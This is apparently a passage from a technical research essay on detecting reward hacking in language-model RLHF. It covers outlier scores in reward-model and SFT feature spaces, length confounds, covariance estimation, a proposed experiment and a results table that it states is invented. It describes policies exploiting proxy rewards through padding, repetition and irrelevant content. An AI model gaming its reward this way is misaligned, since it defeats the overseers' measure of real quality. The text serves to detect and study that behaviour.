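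The simplest control is to include length as a competing score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, where they compared eight uncertainty methods on questions with a single correct answer and tried seven ways of judging correctness. Length alone was competitive with the uncertainty methods when they judged correctness by word overlap or embedding similarity with a reference answer, but it came last when a language model judged correctness.

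Some of the correctness measures favored short answers, and some of the uncertainty methods gave long answers higher uncertainty, so the two agreed because of length rather than correctness. Santilli and colleagues also proved that shared errors of this kind bias the AUROC, much as gold errors related to an outlier score bias that score's covariance with the gap.

A gold-reward test replaces the correctness measure with a gold model. If response length alone predicts the error well, the bias may therefore be in the gold model rather than the proxy. Language model judges agreed best with human labels on these questions, but they may be less reliable on open-ended ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites earlier findings that, as a judge, GPT-4 favors verbose answers, and that correcting for length raised one automatic benchmark's agreement with human votes from 0.94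 to 0.98.

Editing responses gives the most direct evidence about cause and effect. The verbose rewrites that Fein and colleagues made of correct math answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. Researchers could score both versions with the proxy and gold models and compute the outlier score in each feature space. If padding raises the outlier score but not the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, the outlier score is producing false alarms because of length. If padding raises both, the outlier score is detecting an error that padding causes.

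Rewriting a response to change its length also changes its wording, so the experiment should include a second rewrite that keeps the original length. Padding written on request may also differ from the padding a policy learns to produce, so edits should supplement the other methods rather than replace them.

### When padding is the error

All of these controls discard real signal if the policy raises its reward by padding its answers. In that case, length is part of the error, and an outlier score that rises with padding is working as intended. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking.

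Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, replaced the learned proxy reward with simple formulas, trained policies on them with PPO, and scored the results with a 34-billion-parameter gold model. The first formula measured only length, as the number of words divided by 100. With this formula, gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Controlling for length in this run would remove much of the error that an outlier score is supposed to detect.

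Singhal and colleagues had earlier gotten better results with a length-only reward. On WebGPT, a policy trained on it beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, nearly matching the 58% for a policy trained on a learned reward model. Kim and Seo point out that those runs lasted at most 400 steps. The earlier formula also rewarded length only up to a target, so adding words beyond that target did not raise the reward.

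The later formulas show that length and error do not always increase together. The second multiplied length by the share of three-word sequences that were unique, so a 300-word answer with 60% unique sequences would get 1.8, and a 200-word answer with no repetition would get 2.0. The third also multiplied by the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the answer. On Anthropic HH, the Spearman correlation between proxy and gold reward across checkpoints was −0.66 for length alone, 0.05 with the repetition term and 0.86 with both terms. Each figure comes from only about ten checkpoints, but the pattern was similar on a second dataset.

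The policies trained on these three formulas gave average responses of 351, 285 and 305 tokens. The third policy's responses were slightly longer than the second's, but its gold reward tracked its proxy reward much more closely. Repetition and irrelevant content caused much of the harm, and responses of the same length can differ in both. An outlier score that detects these problems should therefore keep some of its correlation with the gap between proxy and gold reward after controlling for length. Responses from the policy trained directly on the gold model also grew from 126 to 220 tokens, so penalizing every long answer would sacrifice some real improvements.

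The same ambiguity affects InfoRM. Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with it gave shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model, and that penalizing Mahalanobis distance in the latent space shortened them further. The penalty may have removed padding or discouraged long answers in general. Comparing hacked and normal responses of similar length would help distinguish these explanations.

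The objection is a reason to report the original correlation, the controlled correlation, and the result for length alone. The original correlation shows how well the score works as a warning sign, including any benefit from detecting padding, while the controlled one shows what the score adds to a word count. In the example above, A is the better choice for someone who can use only one outlier score and can't use length. But length is always available, so B is the more useful score to add to it.

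Another option is to keep the useful part of the length effect. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a line that predicts a model's uncertainty from the length of its output and keep only what the line doesn't explain. For translation, where quality hardly depended on length, they stopped there. For summaries and math problems, where quality did vary with length, they added that trend back. The corrected values were better at ranking outputs by quality than the original ones. For an outlier score, the equivalent would be

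$$s_{\mathrm{adj}} = s - \hat s(L) + \hat\Delta(L)$$

where $\hat s(L)$ and $\hat\Delta(L)$ are the score and gap predicted from length on separate prompts, after putting both on a common scale. Both feature spaces get the same $\hat\Delta(L)$, so neither gains an advantage from being more sensitive to length. To see whether the outlier score contributes anything, the result should be compared with $\hat\Delta(L)$ alone.

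Researchers should also fit the length baseline on some training runs and test it on others. A rule that treats long responses as suspicious would miss the policy whose answers shrank to one token, while a measure of distance from ordinary responses might be high for both long and one-token answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that fixing a single bias can lead optimization to exploit another, so a length rule may also fail after developers correct a proxy's length bias. If an outlier score still works on such runs, it has an advantage over a word count that a correlation within one run can't show.

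## Comparing feature spaces on equal terms

Suppose an outlier score from a pretrained encoder tracks the reward gap better than one from a reward model, even after controlling for length. The difference may have nothing to do with preference training if the encoder is a larger network, or if its score uses fewer dimensions or a different reference set.

No study appears to have made a matched comparison of feature spaces against gold rewards. *RewardUQ* comes closest. It compared networks before and after reward training, but it used fixed benchmark pairs, and switching networks changed the rewards as well as the uncertainties. A matched test uses a single proxy for the rewards, so that both outlier scores are tested against the same gaps between proxy and gold rewards.

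### Which networks and layers to compare

The cleanest comparison is between the same network before and after preference training. Zhang et al. and Miao et al. both started their reward models from an SFT model, so that would be the "before" network in their experiments. Using the original pretrained network instead would mix the effect of instruction tuning with that of preference training. Computing the score in the pretrained network, the SFT model and the reward model separates the two effects.

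Preference training also exposes the network to many new responses, which may change its features whatever the labels are. A useful control is another copy of the SFT model, trained the same way on the same pairs but with the chosen response in each pair picked at random. If outlier scores from this copy improve as much as those from the proxy, the preference labels didn't cause the improvement.

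Features usually come from the last layer, but this may put the pretrained network at a disadvantage, because its last layer is specialized for predicting the next token. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear reward heads on models that process images and text, and an earlier layer gave better results than the last one at every model size. *CoRe* built reward models on different blocks of a video generator, and the one built on block 8 predicted held-out preferences most accurately. It seems best to compare the same layer in both networks first, then the best layer of each, chosen on separate training runs.

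The pooling method can also favor one network. A reward head usually reads the final token's vector, so preference training teaches the network to collect information about the whole response there. SFT encourages this less. Averaging over all tokens, as *Pessimism's Paradox* did, is more neutral, and testing both methods in both networks takes little compute.

Even with the layer and pooling fixed, a distance may miss information that the features contain. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tried to detect when superficial edits, such as a fake reviewer's note about factual errors, had made an 8-billion-parameter reward model's preferences unreliable. On two kinds of edit absent from calibration, detectors using the raw features stayed close to chance. Detectors using features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a feature vector as a longer, mostly zero vector, did far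 better. A comparison of two networks should therefore apply such a transformation to both or neither.

### How dimension affects the score

Irrelevant directions obscure a shift in a single direction, as the comparison of 768 and 50 features showed. With $d$ normally distributed features, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of $d$ and a variance of $2d$. A shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction adds 25 to the mean, and a shift of 0.2 in every direction adds $0.04d$. The last two columns give these increases as multiples of the squared distance's standard deviation.

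| Dimensions | Standard deviation of squared distance | Shift of 5 in one direction | Shift of 0.2 in every direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| 128 | 16.0 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 0.28 | 1.8 |

The concentrated shift gives an AUROC of about 91 with 64 dimensions and about 58 with 4,096. The slight shift in every direction is much easier to detect with 4,096 dimensions. A narrow feature space is therefore better than a wide one at finding one gross abnormality, but worse at finding a general drift in style.

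Ren and colleagues found a concentrated shift in an image classifier. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, as the reference set and a similar set, CIFAR-10, as the outliers. Only the 120 directions with the most variance separated the two sets. The remaining directions contributed so much to the total outlier score that its AUROC was only 75.

A fair comparison projects both feature spaces to the same number of dimensions. The usual method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the reference set varies most. That would have worked on the photographs, but it could fail on hacked responses, which seem to differ mainly in low-variance directions in InfoRM's latent space. The choice of directions in a random projection does not depend on variance. But if we first rescale the features to equal variance in every direction, a random projection from 4,096 to 128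 dimensions keeps only 1/32 of a squared shift on average, so the squared shift of 25 becomes 0.78. Since neither method is safe alone, researchers could compute the results for 64, 128, 512 and all dimensions and check whether the same network performs best at every size.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix estimated from $d$ or fewer reference responses has no inverse. *Pessimism's Paradox* used about 220 reference responses, the square root of its number of training examples. That is enough for cosine distance, which requires only an average vector, but far too few for Mahalanobis distance in the 2,048 dimensions of its reward models.

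A sample somewhat larger than $d$ causes a less obvious problem. With $n$ normally distributed reference responses, a new and perfectly ordinary response has an average squared distance of about

$$\frac{d}{1-d/n}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 reference responses, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary new response averages about 23,000, compared with about 4,096 for the reference responses, so every new response looks extreme. Even with 50,000 reference responses, a chi-squared test meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses would flag more than 90% of them. In 128 dimensions with 5,000 reference responses, it would flag about 2%. The simplest remedy is to set the cutoff from SFT responses that weren't used to estimate the mean and covariance, instead of from the chi-squared distribution.

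Estimation noise also worsens the ranking of responses, which a new cutoff can't fix. It multiplies the standardized effect of a shift by about $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of reference responses. In 4,096 dimensions, the concentrated shift of 0.28 falls to 0.12 with 5,000 reference responses and to 0.26 with 50,000. Using the same sample size for two feature spaces is therefore fair only if they have the same number of dimensions.

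Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable by mixing the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha \bar v I$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average variance of the features and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Like the regularizer in the leverage score, shrinkage reduces the weight of directions with little variance. Suppose $\bar v = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, and one direction has a variance of 0.01. A shift of 5 standard deviations (0.5 units) along it adds 25 to the squared distance without shrinkage, but only $0.25/0.109 \approx 2.3$ with it. If hacked responses differ in such directions, strong shrinkage makes them harder to detect. Researchers can choose $\alpha$ in each space by how well the resulting normal distribution fits held-out reference responses, which requires no gold rewards.

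### What a linear change can't do

Shrinking a feature direction leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, as the repetitiveness example showed. Without covariance shrinkage or projection, the same holds for any invertible linear change of the features. If every vector $s$ becomes $As+b$, the mean and covariance change along with it:

$$\big(A(s-\mu)\big)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A(s-\mu) = (s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

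Preference training that only rotated and stretched the features would therefore leave every outlier score unchanged. If the scores differ between the two networks, training changed the features in some other way, for example by discarding information or combining features nonlinearly.

It also weakens one intuitive argument for reward model features, that training amplifies whatever matters for the reward. Multiplying the direction of the reward head by 100 has no effect on the unregularized distance, which counts that direction as one among 4,096. Amplification matters only for scores that depend on feature scale, such as Euclidean distance, cosine distance, leverage with a substantial $\lambda$, and any distance after shrinkage or principal component analysis. For these scores, it makes sense to standardize each feature on the reference set first.

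This property can also be used to test the code. Multiplying all features by a random invertible matrix should leave the distances unchanged, up to rounding error.

### What the reference set makes an outlier

Zhang and colleagues measured leverage relative to the preference data, so a high score means that the reward head had little training data similar to the response. Miao and colleagues measured distance from SFT responses, which is high when the policy has moved away from its starting point.

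A response's outlier score can differ depending on whether it is measured against SFT responses or the preference data. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in SFT responses, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the preference data. Responses at 3 and −3 are both 3 standard deviations from the SFT mean. Relative to the preference data, the response at 3 is 0.5 standard deviations from the mean, while the one at −3 is 2.5 away. A policy that learns to write more like the preferred answers may therefore look increasingly abnormal by Miao and colleagues' definition while the proxy remains reliable.

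The theoretical argument for InfoRM's distance assumes that the preference data come from the SFT model, but the experiments don't meet this assumption. Miao and colleagues trained their SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared online, and their reward models on Anthropic's datasets, whose responses came from a different language model.

In the original synthetic setup of Gao and colleagues, the starting policy wrote the comparison data, so the two reference sets have nearly the same distribution and the experiment can't show which is better. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the responses in existing datasets and replaced only the labels, so the two sets' distributions may differ.

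Yu and colleagues used the policy's own answers in place of the reward model's training data, and suggested that reusing the reward model's training prompts would be ideal. The prompts matter because an ordinary poem is an outlier when compared with a reference set of answers to math problems.

Both reference sets should also contain only model-written responses to similar prompts, because a reference set of human-written answers could make every policy response an outlier. A similar problem arose in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, where two reward heads trained on pairs with model-written rejected captions learned to tell human authors from models.

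Using the proxy's training pairs as the reference set creates another asymmetry. The proxy has been fitted to those pairs and may represent them differently from new ones, whereas the SFT model was not trained on their labels. Held-out pairs avoid this problem, but the theory behind leverage calls for the training pairs, so leverage is worth computing with both sets.

### Could AdvPO and InfoRM both be right?

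Dimension offers one way to reconcile Zhang and colleagues' positive result for ordinary reward model features with Miao and colleagues' negative one.

Suppose overoptimization moves a typical response 5 standard deviations in one of 4,096 directions. This adds 25 to the squared distance, which is 0.28 standard deviations for a single response, too small to stand out in a plot. But the average over 64 responses, the batch size in Zhang and colleagues' PPO runs, has a standard error of 11.3, so the same increase is 2.2 standard errors. The average score can therefore rise clearly along the trajectory while single outliers remain mostly noise. In InfoRM's 128 dimensions, the same shift would be 1.6 standard deviations for each response.

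The difference in reference sets could also explain the result. Distance from SFT responses in ordinary features may increase because of harmless style changes that bring the policy closer to the preference data. Leverage relative to the preference data would not count those changes as unusual.

Both explanations are untested, and the calculation is only approximate for leverage, which isn't centered. To test them, researchers could reduce ordinary reward model features to 128 dimensions, then compute distances from each reference set using both these features and InfoRM's latent space. If the ordinary features match InfoRM's performance after the reduction, dimension was the problem. If they match it only after a change of reference set, the problem was how outliers were defined. If they never match it, the information bottleneck probably contributes something of its own. Testing a reward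 model with a 128-dimensional layer but no information penalty would help confirm that.

### The full experiment

1. Fine-tune a pretrained network on example answers to get the SFT model. Pick two gold models, both larger than the proxy and from other model families.
2. Take a preference dataset whose responses came from other language models, relabel it with the main gold model and flip 25% of the labels, as Coste and colleagues did.
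3. Train five proxies from the SFT model with different random seeds, and a coin-flip copy for each. Train two more proxies for choosing settings.
4. Optimize a separate policy against each proxy with PPO and no KL penalty. Also draw a large best-of-n pool from the SFT model. Save ten PPO checkpoints that cover both the rise and the fall of the gold reward.
5. At each checkpoint, sample eight responses to each of 500 held-out prompts. This gives 40,000 responses per run and 200,000 for the five main seeds.
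6. Score every response with the proxy and both gold models, and compute the reward error after aligning the scales.
7. Compute the outlier scores in the pretrained, SFT, coin-flip and proxy networks, using the same layers, pooling methods, reference sets, dimensions and formulas.
8. Compute the baselines, which are response length, the log ratio between the policy and the SFT model, and the disagreement among the five proxies. Add the same outlier scores from a randomly initialized network.
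9. Apply a decision rule written down before step 4.

The number of prompts needed is modest. Wolf and colleagues evaluated 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 training steps. A within-prompt comparison also needs several responses to each prompt. Training takes more compute than scoring. With 7-billion-parameter models on eight A100 GPUs, Zhang and colleagues needed about a day to train each reward model and two days for each PPO run. At that rate, training the seven proxies, their policies and the five coin-flip copies would take about 26 days on one such machine.

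The two extra seeds can be used to choose the main setting, so that the five main seeds test only that one. Two layers, two pooling methods, two reference sets and three formulas give 24 versions of the score for each network. If each version's result has a standard error of 0.02, and the errors are independent, the best of 24 equally good versions will look about 0.04 better than it is. *RewardUQ* reduced this problem by tuning on one dataset and reporting results on another. Results for the other 23 versions are still worth reporting, but they shouldn't decide the outcome.

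The main statistic could be the average Spearman correlation between outlier score and error among responses to the same prompt at the same checkpoint, after controlling for length, at checkpoints past the peak in gold reward. For best-of-n, each prompt's pool takes the place of a checkpoint. A reasonable rule declares one network's features better if

- the difference in this correlation is at least 0.05,
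- its 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero,
- at least four of the five seeds agree on the direction, and
- the second gold model gives a difference in the same direction.

If the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the two are practically equivalent. Any other result is unresolved. The 0.05 threshold is a judgment, but fixing it in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that suits the result.

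### A hypothetical result

All numbers in this table are invented. They are within-prompt correlations between outlier score and reward error. The difference is the proxy's correlation minus the SFT model's.

| Trajectory | Length control | SFT model | Coin-flip copy | Proxy | Difference (95% interval) | Seeds favoring proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) | 5 of 5 |
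| PPO | Yes | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.16) | 5 of 5 |
| Best-of-n | No | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) | 1 of 5 |
| Best-of-n | Yes | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) | 3 of 5 |

If the second gold model gives the same result for PPO, the proxy's features satisfy every condition, and controlling for length hardly changes the difference. The coin-flip copy is close to the SFT model, so the improvement comes from the preferences, not from extra training on similar text. These results alone don't justify using the score. If disagreement among the five proxies has a correlation of 0.25 after controlling for length, an ensemble is more accurate, and the outlier score's only advantage is that it takes less compute.

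In the best-of-n comparison, the SFT model seems better without length control and the proxy seems better with it. The interval of −0.03 to 0.09 includes zero but also differences well above 0.05, so under the rule the comparison is unresolved rather than a tie. To show that a true difference of 0.03 is below 0.05, the interval would have to extend less than 0.02 to either side instead of 0.06. If most of the uncertainty comes from the seeds, that would take more than nine times as many seeds, or over 45.

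The evidence comes only from PPO, and averaging the two length-controlled differences would hide that. The average would be 0.07, which is above the threshold, but it would be of little use to someone who wants a score for best-of-n sampling.

### Using each score as a penalty

A final test is to subtract each outlier score from the proxy reward and measure the gold reward of the resulting responses. Best-of-n is a good place to start because it needs the least compute: the same pool of responses can be reused for every score and penalty weight.

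Both scores should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on SFT responses, so that equal weights give roughly equal penalties. Each score's weight can then be the one with the highest gold reward on validation prompts, chosen from the same number of candidate weights. Miao and colleagues showed that their outlier proportion could also guide this choice, since it stayed low at weights of 0.1 and above. This is useful when no gold reward exists, but in a comparison it would favor whichever penalty best lowers its own score.

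In PPO, a penalty can also change the effective learning rate. Zhang and colleagues noticed that subtracting from the reward slowed learning, so they rescaled the penalized reward to its original size. Without that step, a penalty might appear to prevent overoptimization when it only delays it. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, with a plain KL penalty as a baseline, would reveal such a delay. In Miao and colleagues' experiments with InfoRM on Llama2-7B, the distance penalty beat a KL penalty by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness prompts but only by 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness prompts.

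The ensemble baseline needs a rule for turning several rewards into one. Hahami and colleagues show that the average, the lowest reward, and the average minus a variance penalty are all limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\tau}\Big)$$

For rewards of 0, 2 and 4, the average is 2 and the lowest is 0. With $\tau = 1$ the formula gives 0.96.

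The feature space with the higher rank correlation may not give the better penalty, because rank correlation measures only the order of the scores, and their size also affects the penalty. Outlier scores of 1, 2 and 4 have the same order as their squares, 1, 4 and 16, but penalizing the squares is much harsher on the last response. Hahami and colleagues' formula leads to a penalty on the variance, which corresponds to squared leverage, while Zhang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues penalize the unsquared quantities. Both the squared and unsquared penalties are worth trying.

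The correlation also weights all responses to a prompt equally, but best-of-n selection depends on the few with the highest proxy rewards. A score that ranks 990 mediocre responses well and the top ten badly would have a high correlation but be a poor penalty.

A penalty can also work by measuring answer quality directly, and Yu and colleagues' penalty may have done so on BigBench-Hard. The pattern was similar on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems. Accuracy at $n = 512$ was 8.5% with the reward alone, 10.1% with the reward and the penalty, and 11.9% with prediction error alone.

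Once the outlier score is added to the PPO objective as a penalty, training favors responses with a high proxy reward and a low outlier score. Reward model features may be easier to exploit because the same vector determines both the reward and the penalty, whereas SFT features come from a different network. The SFT features could therefore provide the better penalty even if their outlier score correlates less with the error on the original trajectory. Repeating the correlation test on responses from the penalized policies would show which score still tracks the error.
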